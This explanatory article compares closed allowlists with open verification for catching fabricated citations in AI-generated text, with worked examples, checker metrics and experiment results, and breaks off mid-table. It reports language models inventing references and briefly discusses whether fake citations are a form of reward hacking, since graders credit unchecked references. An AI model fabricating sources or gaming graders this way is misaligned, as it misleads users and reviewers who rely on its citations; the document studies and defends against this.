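# Closed allowlists versus open verification for catching fabricated sources in AI-generated text

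## Fabricated sources and two ways to stop them

A fabricated source is a cited work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce one when a user asks for references. It may be a journal article or a court decision, with names, a date and a page number. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York in which lawyers relied on nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. Fabricated references have also become more common in biomedical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

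A closed allowlist prevents fabricated sources by restricting citations to a fixed, vetted collection, such as a legal publisher's database. Open verification lets people and programs cite any source, then checks each citation. An allowlist excludes real works that are missing from the collection, while a checker can flag a valid reference or miss a fabricated one.

### Why a language model can cite a work that does not exist

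A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The references in that text follow a format (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages) regular enough for a model to learn as reliably as it learns spelling. The contents do not follow such a pattern. For example, the name of a court case does not determine the volume and page where a publisher printed it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, meaning that no rule settles whether one is true if the training text did not contain it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of pet photographs. An algorithm with enough pictures can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

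For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles would suit his field but were wrong, and none of the chatbots had searched the web.

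The same paper derives a statistical reason for errors like these. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, then sorts them using only the probability the model assigns to each. The model's error rate when generating text must be at least roughly twice the error rate of this sorting. The bound is useful when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text. References meet the first condition, since a real case has a handful of correct citations and an enormous number of possible wrong ones. Errors are most likely on rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Much the same presumably applies to an obscure article that only one other paper mentions.

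OpenAI stresses that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this answer, because most tests give a point for a correct response and nothing for a blank, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Citations also tempt graders to give credit without checking. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that an invented reference looks as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check it, and checking takes a lot of work. Naboulsi leaves open whether training on such judgments actually causes fabrication.

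A language model does not consult a catalogue during ordinary text generation. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) states that the part of the model that emits text "produces tokens, not citations" (tokens are the word fragments from which a model builds its output). That part keeps no record linking a sentence to the documents behind it. The author, title, venue, year and identifier in a reference can each be wrong separately, and Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that a model working from memory cannot distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, compares this to asking a person to cite papers without looking anything up.

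Most current chat systems can look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model answers from them rather than from memory alone. This does a good deal to reduce fabrication but less to ensure that the model represents the documents accurately, because it can still cite a document for a claim the document doesn't support.

### Five ways a citation can be wrong

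An American legal citation gives the names of the parties, then a volume, a reporter (a printed series of decisions) and a page. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644, begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the *United States Reports*. Together, the volume, reporter and page form an identifier, a code that points to one work, like a journal article's DOI. Some decisions have only a number in Westlaw, a subscription database, which lawyers cite in the form "2019 WL 1396975".

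*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation faults in court filings into five kinds.

| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent work | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Database lookup |
| Name that does not match the identifier | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Database lookup |
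| Wrong page | A brief points to page 511 of a volume for a passage on page 514. | Text of the opinion, with its page numbers |
| False quotation | A plaintiff quoted a line on courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct from *Chambers v. NASCO*. The line is not in the decision. | Text of the opinion |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content. The opinion does not address the point. | Text of the opinion |

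The researchers constructed the wrong-page example for a test set; the others come from real filings. The right-hand column follows the division in their companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson). A catalogue of cases holds names and numbers, so it can show that a case is missing or that its number belongs to another case, but not what a judge wrote. Page errors are hard to check even with the text of the opinion, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

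Two kinds of check correspond to this division. An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and matches its stated title, authors and identifier. A support check tests whether the work contains the quoted words and backs the claim. Passing the existence check doesn't show that the work supports the claim, and many of the worst citations, those that attribute invented law to a real judge, would pass it.

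The scheme applies to science with little change. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates failures of support with short constructed cases. In one, the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, but the citing paper says 50%. In another, the citing paper presents a finding about Twitter as a finding about all social media. A reader needs the source passage to notice either error.

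Existence checks also have hard cases. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine plausible and partly real elements into a publication that does not exist. One example cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only tests whether the identifier resolves would accept it. İlter counts such a reference as fabricated, which seems right because nobody wrote the work it describes.

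A mistyped citation to a real source is different from a fabricated one. One brief from before AI drafting gave volume 216 for *Vela v. City of Houston* instead of 276, but the case is real and a clerk can find it by name. An audit that counts typing errors as invented works will report far more fabrications than there are.

### Two designs and what each does with a list

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, sells a familiar example of a closed allowlist, the research assistant Lexis+ AI. It answers questions from what a company director calls the "closed universe" of LexisNexis content (Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*), and a validation step checks whether the cases it cites are real and links them to the source. According to the same article, the company does not promise perfection and tells users to review any citation without a link. Lexis+ AI is therefore designed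 as an allowlist, but it does not guarantee that every citation is real.

In science, Elsevier's Scopus AI works similarly. It writes summaries with references from abstracts in Scopus, the company's database of peer-reviewed research, and it searches only documents published since 2003, according to the help page *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)*. It therefore excludes a sound article from 1995 because of its date, even though the article exists.

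An everyday example of open verification in law is a free citation lookup service from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that maintains CourtListener, a public database of court opinions. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as an answer to the problem that the ChatGPT brief had made famous. A user sends up to about fifty pages of text. The service extracts each case citation, corrects non-standard abbreviations, searches the database and returns a code: 200 if it finds the case, 300 if several cases match, and 404 if the citation has a valid form but the database has no match. It does not look up statutes or law journal articles, and someone else must determine whether the cases it finds support the argument.

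In a university, the same work often falls to whoever marks the dissertation. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sets out a manual routine for computer science teachers. The marker looks up each reference in an index such as Crossref (where publishers register DOIs), PubMed or Google Scholar, and flags it if the DOI or link is dead or no record matches the title. The marker then compares the authors, year, venue and page numbers of the remaining references with the records. Some programs automate these steps and go further. *RefVerifier* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that retrieves the full text after confirming that a source exists, so that the claim citing it can be checked against it.

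Both designs depend on a list of works. An allowlist uses it before or during writing to limit what may be cited, while open verification checks finished references against it. More importantly, an allowlist rules out any work missing from the list, even a real one, whereas open verification treats a missing work as one that needs further checking.

That second meaning is easy to lose in practice. A reviewer for LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) tested a checker that relies on CourtListener with a mixture of real and made-up cases. The tool displayed the same "not found" message for the made-up cases and for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. İlter wants checkers to also separate "not found" from "not checked", because a search that failed for technical reasons is not evidence either way. *RefVerifier* uses the label "unvalidatable" for works that no index would be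 expected to hold, such as unpublished manuscripts. A court or journal that ignores these distinctions and rejects whatever a database lacks has in effect adopted a very long closed allowlist.

Neither a closed allowlist nor open verification ensures by itself that a source supports the claim it is cited for, so both also need a check for support. Tay points out that research assistants that search a curated collection can virtually rule out references to works that do not exist, but can still misstate what a real work found.

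### What to measure

Coverage is the share of real, citable works that a collection or database contains. When coverage is low, an allowlist makes real works uncitable, and open verification leaves references that someone must track down by hand.

The remaining measures describe a checker's performance. For example, suppose a checker reads 100 references, 5 fabricated and 95 sound, and flags 4 of the fabricated ones and 19 of the sound ones.

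- The base rate is the share of all references that are fabricated before any check, here 5%.
- Recall is the share of fabricated or faulty references that the checker flags, here 4 out of 5, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags, here 19 out of 95, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged references that really are fabricated or faulty, here 4 out of 23, or about 17%.

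Recall and precision are easy to confuse, and a vendor that advertises only one gives an incomplete account of its checker's accuracy. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall, however many of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate of errors, even if the checker stays the same. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of their excerpts from real briefs and say that this share does not reflect real documents. Where errors are rarer, a larger share of the same checker's flags would be wrong, because there would be fewer real errors to catch.

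Coverage, false alarms and gaming matter most when choosing between the designs. False alarms burden honest writers, who must prove that a real source is real. Gaming means deliberately getting a worthless source accepted, either by getting it onto the list or by writing a reference that passes the check. Some lists resist gaming better than others. As Tay explains, Google Scholar creates placeholder records for some cited works it cannot match to any document, so a paper that nobody wrote can gain an entry and even a citation count. A checker that accepts any mention on the web as proof that a source exists can be fooled in the same way.

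## How the two designs work and where each must err

A closed allowlist can be an instruction, which a model may not follow, or software that prevents the model from citing anything not on the list. Open verification is a series of steps, most of which can accept a fabricated source or reject a real one.

### Telling the model what it may cite

The simplest allowlist is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to cite only the documents supplied. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested such a rule in *Paper Pilot* on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and the more capable GPT-5.2. They gave each model four real papers from the preprint archive arXiv and asked for a literature review on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. The four papers did not cover the last two subtopics, so a model could meet the request only by citing other sources. The prompt let the model cite anything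 it knew in half of the 90 drafts, and in the other half restricted citations to the four papers and asked for a visible placeholder wherever they gave no support.

Without the rule, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, or 25%. Only seven of these had an identifier that did not exist. In the other 27, the model attached an invented author or year to a real identifier, for example crediting "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" with an unrelated bioinformatics paper. GPT-4o mini fabricated no citations, but it covered every unsupported subtopic in confident prose without a citation. With the rule, the two models fabricated none of 168 citations and marked 88 of the 90 gaps with a placeholder.

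The rule also excluded real papers. Without it, GPT-5.2 had cited 41 real papers from outside the set, and under the rule it cited none. None of the 168 citations produced under the rule was fabricated, but fabrication can still happen because an instruction only makes some outputs less likely. GPT-5.2 produced 60 of those citations, and the 95% confidence interval for its fabrication rate runs up to 6%. Jha and colleagues also found that the rule is less effective when a user insists on more citations.

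### Letting software print the reference

With a stricter allowlist, the model never writes the reference itself. It outputs a document number, and ordinary software looks up the number and prints the details. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes such a system. The user supplies documents, and software divides them into sentences. The model writes its answer with short pointers in a fixed format, and software converts the pointers into quotations and locations.

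Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model is asked about the grass, it answers "green" and adds a pointer. The software replaces the pointer with the document's first sentence, copied from the file. The model never retypes the quotation, so it cannot alter it. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that every pointer leads to a supplied document. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, traces this way of quoting to Matt Yeung, who called it "deterministic quoting".

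The open-source library citeformer applies the same idea to whole bibliographies. According to its *Guarantees* document, it numbers the sources and, on models that run on the user's own machine, sets the probability of any other number to zero. With most commercial models, it relies on the provider to reject an answer that contains an invalid number. The library then prints the reference list without involving the model. In the developers' test, the prompt told the model to cite sources 7 and 8 when only six existed. The model did so every time unless the library's restriction was on, which made those citations impossible.

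These systems rule out non-existent sources, but they don't ensure that the citation is right. A model could write that the grass is blue and cite a real passage that says "The grass is green." citeformer lists search quality among the things it does not guarantee, because a model that has to cite something will cite irrelevant passages if it receives nothing better. citeformer also offers a separate check of whether the source implies the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a failure that this check would miss, in which a model answers from memory and then adds a citation that happens to fit. The source exists and may even support the sentence, but the answer did not come from it.

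The guarantee also holds only if software supplies every reference. Retrieval from a known collection makes invented web addresses impossible by design, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), but commercial systems with web search may still write some addresses from memory. Labels can also be wrong. In Anthropic's example, the citation shows the title the user typed when supplying the document, so a mislabelled file would produce a real quotation under a false title.

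### A tree of valid identifiers

A long list of works will not fit in a prompt. Constrained decoding enforces such a list while the model writes. A model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Software stores the permitted identifiers as a prefix tree, in which identifiers that begin alike share a branch. At each step it sets to zero the probability of every token that does not lead towards a permitted identifier. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the software rescales them. In the notation of Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, this is a division by a normalising term. In words, for each allowed token:

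new probability = old probability ÷ sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens

*Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example tree that holds three identifiers, 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3. Suppose each stands for a paper in a vetted collection, and a model must cite one of them for some claim. The model's probabilities also cover papers outside the collection. It assigns a total probability of 0.30 to identifiers that begin with 1, 0.20 to those that begin with 2, and 0.50 to those that begin with 3.

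1. No permitted identifier begins with 2, so the software sets that digit to zero. The other two add up to 0.80. Digit 1 now has 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 and digit 3 has 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The model takes the likelier digit, 3.
2. After 3, only 1 leads anywhere. It gets a probability of 1, although the model itself gave it only 0.20.
3. After 3-1, the model gives 0.5 to digit 1, 0.4 to digit 2 and 0.1 to digit 3. The collection has no paper 3-1-1, so digit 2 rises to 0.8 and digit 3 to 0.2. The output is 3-1-2.

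The paper is certain to exist, but it is a bad choice if the model also initially gave 1-2-1 a probability of 0.25. The table compares the probabilities the three papers should have, given the model's information, with those the step-by-step procedure gives them.

| Permitted paper | Model's original probability | Correct share among permitted papers | Probability under constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
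| 1-2-1 | 0.25 | 83% | 37.5% |
| 3-1-2 | 0.04 | 13% | 50% |
| 3-1-3 | 0.01 | 3% | 12.5% |

The model chose digit 3 at the first step because of papers that were not in the collection, and the software blocked those papers only after that choice. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that even a model with perfect information about which documents are relevant makes this kind of error, because each step applies only the constraint on the next token. The error does not arise if engineers train the model on the same collection it will search. Many systems also follow several branches at once, which in this example would recover 1-2-1 but still rank it second.

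Research systems already find scientific papers this way. *GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses prefix trees containing 184,288 identifiers for 11,359 papers on language technology. Each identifier is a short phrase about a paper's problem, method, results or contributions, cut to twelve tokens. The trees guarantee that a result is a valid paper but not that it is relevant, so a second filter drops any paper with no link to the query in a separate map of related papers.

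The length of an allowlist is less of an obstacle than it was. Xu and Bouyarmane report that OpenAI's interface accepts at most 1,000 permitted values and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120, while their method handles about 100,000. Su and colleagues restricted a recommendation model at YouTube to 20 million recent videos, adding almost no delay. Those videos have compact codes designed for the purpose, so the result may not apply directly to titles or court citations, but it suggests that an allowlist of millions of works is feasible.

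A tree has no branch for "nothing here fits" unless someone adds one. In the worked example, most of the papers the model favoured were outside the collection, but the output doesn't show this. The prompt in *Paper Pilot* was less strict, but its placeholders at least marked where a source was missing.

### Checking a finished reference

İlter publishes his checking procedure as an algorithm, and other checkers follow much the same order.

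1. The program extracts the references from the document. PDF files cause trouble here because the extracted text often loses its spaces. In the first version of İlter's audit, the program joined DOIs to the words after them and then reported that the identifiers did not work. This explains 116 of the 154 references that it classed as broken links.
2. It parses each reference into authors, title, venue, year and identifier.
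3. It resolves the identifier and compares the title registered there with the title in the reference. A failure is not always the writer's fault. The Association for Computing Machinery displays some identifiers that look like DOIs but that it never registered.
4. If the identifier does not settle the matter, the program searches a database by title.
5. It scores how similar the closest title is and compares the score with a threshold.
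6. It tries further databases.
7. It sends whatever is left to a person.

For the similarity score, several checkers count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance, and Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, converts it into a score as follows:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

The thresholds vary. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a tool that requires 90%. İlter accepts 85% and calls anything from 50% to 85% a partial match. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) counts a reference as confirmed if it scores 80 or more in at least one database, probable if it scores between 65 and 79, and hallucinated otherwise.

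Suppose a reference gives the real DOI of the paper by Wu and colleagues, 10.1145/3726302.3729934, with the made-up title "Safe Retrieval by Prefix Trees". A program that only checks whether the DOI resolves accepts the reference. İlter's program also fetches the registered title, "Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval", and compares the two. Without spaces and punctuation, the real title has 62 letters and the false one has 26. Turning one into the other takes at least 36 changes, so their similarity is at most 1 − 36/62, or 42%. Because this is below 50%, the program records a mismatch.

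The writer may have copied the wrong DOI for a real paper, so before treating the reference as suspect, the program searches two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex, for the cited title. If it finds a paper with that title, it records a "metadata error", meaning a real work with a faulty identifier. İlter found 30 real works whose identifier belonged to something else. If the program finds no match, it records an "identifier mismatch", and a person examines the reference.

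A smaller alteration is harder to catch. Changing one word of the real title gives "Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Improves Generative Retrieval", which reverses the paper's message. That takes only eight changes, so the similarity is 1 − 8/62, or 87%, and the false title passes at a threshold of 85% but fails at 90%. İlter added a rule for such cases that every word of five or more letters must have a close counterpart in the real title, and "improves" has none. Abbonato's tool instead uses the authors. When the title matches well but the authors do not, it subtracts from the title score half the amount by which the author score falls short of 100. If the authors were all invented, the title score would drop to 87 − 0.5 × 100 = 37, before further penalties.

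A higher threshold stops more altered titles, but it also stops more real references with typing errors or missing subtitles. Abbonato's paper is titled "CheckIfExist: Detecting Citation Hallucinations in the Era of AI-Generated Content". A writer who cites it as "CheckIfExist" gives 12 of its 71 letters, for a similarity of 17%. İlter's program can compare the parts of a title separately, but only parts with at least three substantial words, so this short form would still fail. Fabricated titles can score in the same middle range as real titles that were cited carelessly. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses "title drift" for invented titles that nearly paraphrase a real one but score below 85%.

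Checking several databases helps because none is complete. Crossref has records for more than 140 million works, but it can lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Abbonato's tool therefore also consults Semantic Scholar, which indexes over 200 million papers, and OpenAlex. But more databases also create more disagreements. The tool labels an author as potentially fabricated unless all three databases list that author. Read literally, the published procedure would cast doubt on every real author of a paper that is missing from one of them. Tools also use different databases, as a comparison of five checkers in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) shows, so an obscure reference may pass one tool and fail another.

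Some programs use a language model to check references before the human reviewer does. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) first looks for an exact match and then for similar titles. A small model then compares the reference with the closest candidates and classifies it as valid, partially valid or hallucinated.

Human reviewers also need a rule for deciding which references are fabricated. In an audit of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 239 references whose titles had no match in Semantic Scholar. These were only candidates. If the first reviewer found no credible record of a reference, a second reviewer checked it. A reference counted as hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and some of its details were verifiably false. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) is similarly cautious and requires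 at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, to be wrong when a similar paper exists. Rules like these protect honest authors but will miss some fabricated sources.

### The lookup for court citations

CourtListener's lookup service now covers 18,119,492 citations, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, up from nearly ten million when Lissner announced it. Eyecite, a program the Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, finds the citations in a text, and the service returns one of five codes for each.

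| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has the case. | 576 U.S. 644, which is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | Several cases match. | "1 H. 150", which fits a case in Handy's Ohio Reports and another in the Hawaii Reports |
| 404 | The form is valid, but the database has no match. | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the service does not know the reporter. | 33 Umbrella 422 |
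| 429 | The service did not look up the citation, because the request was too long. | The 251st citation in one request |

The last code means that a citation was not checked, rather than not found. A program that treated every code except 200 as a failure would flag the 251st citation in a long brief as fabricated only because of its position.

The service looks up the citation's numbers, not the case name. If a brief cited the nonexistent "Graham v. Nyquist" as 576 U.S. 644, the service would return 200 along with the record of *Obergefell*. As with a real DOI attached to a false title, the user has to compare the names. Automating that comparison creates other errors. The reviewer for LawSites found that a checker built on CourtListener rejected the real case *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* because of the abbreviations in its name. Better software can fix that problem,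 but it cannot supply cases missing from the database. Liu and colleagues conclude that poor access to case law limits what any automatic checker can do.

### One gap in coverage, two kinds of error

The effect of missing works on a checker follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Fabricated references that the checker flags make up a share pr of all references. Sound references that it flags make up a share (1 − p)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

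precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker looks up 1,000 references, 10 of them fabricated, in a database that covers 97% of real works, and flags every reference it cannot find. It catches 9 of the 10 fabricated references. It also flags the 3% of the 990 real references that are missing from the database, which is about 30. Of roughly 39 flags, 9 are correct, so precision is 23%.

So more than three in four flags are wrong, even though the checker catches 90% of the fabricated references and clears 97% of the real ones. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

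| Base rate | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 77% |
| 1% | 97% | 23% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 75% |
| 0.14% | 97% | 4% |

The last row uses the base rate that İlter found in 50 survey papers on language models. At a base rate of 1%, most flags are correct only if coverage exceeds about 99.1%. A checker can therefore be useful on text where fabrication is common, such as a chatbot's answer from memory, even if most of its flags are wrong on ordinary manuscripts.

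Suppose a publisher uses the same database as an allowlist and enforces it with software. None of the 10 fabricated references can appear, including the one the checker missed, but neither can the 30 real works that the database lacks. With the checker, the same gap in coverage causes about 30 false alarms instead of 30 lost sources.

A false alarm is visible, and the author can clear it by producing the work. When a source is lost, the writer or the model cites something else from the collection or drops the point, and the reader usually doesn't learn that a better source existed.

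The numbers match this closely only if the checker flags the missing works and nothing else. Real checkers also raise false alarms over garbled text and abbreviated names, which an allowlist avoids because software prints the reference. The missing 3% is also skewed toward certain kinds of work. İlter names workshop papers, theses and technical reports as frequent gaps, and Abbonato includes preprints and regional journals among the works Crossref may lack. Under either design, the errors mostly affect people who rely on such works.

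Adding a second database reduces false alarms. If two databases each missed 3% of real works independently of each other, both would miss only 0.09%, so the 1,000 references would produce about one false alarm and precision would rise to 91%. The actual improvement is probably smaller, because a thesis missing from one index is likely to be missing from the next. İlter found 19 real works that were in none of the indexes his program searched. A checker can also accept weaker evidence. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes an audit that treats a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows consistent citations to a work of the same title, even without a clear record of the work itself. This rule accepts real works that no index holds, but it would presumably also accept a fabricated reference that several authors had copied.

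### Exceptions and fast tracks

Many practical systems combine the two designs, for example by allowing exceptions to an allowlist. In *Paper Pilot*, the model cites only approved papers and leaves a placeholder where they don't suffice. The person responsible for the manuscript can then supply another source or drop the claim. Some court rules that name acceptable sources also raise the question of what to do with a work that isn't listed. Allowing exceptions lets in real works missing from the list, but it also lets in fabricated ones unless someone checks each addition.

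The other way is for open verification to check references against a list of known works first. *HalluCiteChecker* describes a tool that starts with local copies of three bibliographies covering computing and related fields, and makes online searches optional. The audit in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* started with its own index, which left 1.54% of references unmatched, and used Google Scholar for the rest. In the example of 1,000 references, this first step would clear about 961 at once and leave 39 for slower searches. It would not reduce the work of support checks.

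*PaperClaw* (2026) describes a research-writing system that applies both designs in sequence. Software builds the bibliography from open scholarly indexes, so the model never writes a reference. A second program then checks each entry by identifier in one index and by title in another, and labels it verified, mismatch, not found or unknown. This check can catch a faulty record from the first index, but the system's coverage is still that of an allowlist, because a real work missing from the indexes never enters the bibliography.

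An allowlist with exceptions and a checker with a fast track send nearly the same references to a person. With the 1,000 references above, both would automatically accept the real works in the database and leave about 40 for review, mostly real works missing from the database. If nobody has time to review them, an allowlist keeps all 40 out, including the 30 real works, while open verification leaves them in the text with a flag, including 9 that are fabricated.

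## Experiments on what models cite from memory, the web and vetted collections

How often a model fabricates a source depends heavily on where it gets its sources. In tests of models released up to May 2026, models citing scientific papers from memory fabricated between 10% and 98% of their references. Legal research tools that search a vetted collection mostly cite real cases, but in a 2024 test, 17% to 33% of their answers contained a false statement or misused a source.

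Researchers wrote the prompts in nearly all of these experiments, and no author reviewed the output to remove bad references in any of them. The rates therefore describe a chatbot's unedited draft. They are not base rates for published papers or court filings, where some authors check their references and others never use a model.

### Scientific papers from memory

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt requested 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, and the models returned 331,809 that a program could read. The program searched for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), then in Google Scholar and on the wider web. It treated a reference as fabricated if it found no title that was at least 90% similar.

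By this rule, 50.3% of the references were fabricated. The researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that the program had correctly rejected 392.

| Model | Released | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
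| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | June 2025 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

A model's average fabrication rate is a poor guide to its rate in any one field. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.8% of its references overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. The average across all models ranged from 28.8% in language technology to 80.2% in digital libraries. The prompt caused at least one of the extreme results. Grok 4 Fast fabricated every reference in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining the titles of papers that the prompt had given as examples.

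Recent dates were the clearest warning sign of fabrication. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were fabricated, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of this rise was unavoidable, because a model working from memory has no information about papers published after its training data ends. The real papers that recurred most often across runs were famous, such as the U-Net paper in computer vision. Both patterns fit the theory that models make most of their errors on facts that rarely appear in the training text.

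*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tests that theory more directly by asking models to say from memory who wrote academic papers. The models invented authors more often for papers with fewer citations. The study's measure of how prevalent a paper is accounts for 52% to 67% of this relationship, depending on the model, so other factors also contribute.

Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed their test. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also checked the other details and included newer models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full. They ran the test in April and July 2026 without web search, and searched for every title in PubMed,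 Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. Another 12.0% named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it, and 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

The five models first released in 2026 had a fabrication rate of 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. A low rate can therefore mean that a model knows more papers or that it answers fewer questions, and distinguishing the two requires counting refusals.

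Models often got details wrong even when they cited real papers. Among references with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. The model typically named the right first author and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. In those references, Opus named the authors correctly 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 28.7%. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

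The choice of passages may have raised these rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues removed a reference they had earlier identified as fabricated, and some of the claims those references supported may have no real source. The models rarely reproduced the old fabrications. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles they offered had an average similarity of 0.34 to the invented ones, so a blocklist of known fabricated references would presumably catch few new ones.

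### How the prompt changes the rate

Asking a model for recent literature can sharply increase fabrication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports an experiment with 144 questions from six areas of scholarship, four models and five versions of the prompt. The 2,880 runs produced 17,443 citations, all from memory.

The baseline prompt asked for one paragraph with five citations. The other four changed it as follows:

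- **Recent years:** the model could cite only works from a stated period, which always ended in 2025 and typically covered five years.
- **Survey:** the model had to compare three or four approaches and give eight citations.
- **Non-disclosure:** the model was not to claim access to documents memorised in training, as some commercial writing assistants require.
- **Combined:** all three conditions applied, with eight citations.

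A program searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the closest record on four details, each from 0 to 1:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

It labelled citations scoring 0.85 or above as existing, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and those in between as unresolved. A citation with a real paper's title, year and venue but entirely invented authors would score 0.80 and count as unresolved.

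Each cell in the table shows the percentage of citations labelled existing, then the percentage labelled fabricated. The rest were unresolved.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 6.8 / 36.9 | 9.0 / 44.2 |
| Recent years | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 1.4 / 45.5 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 54.7 |
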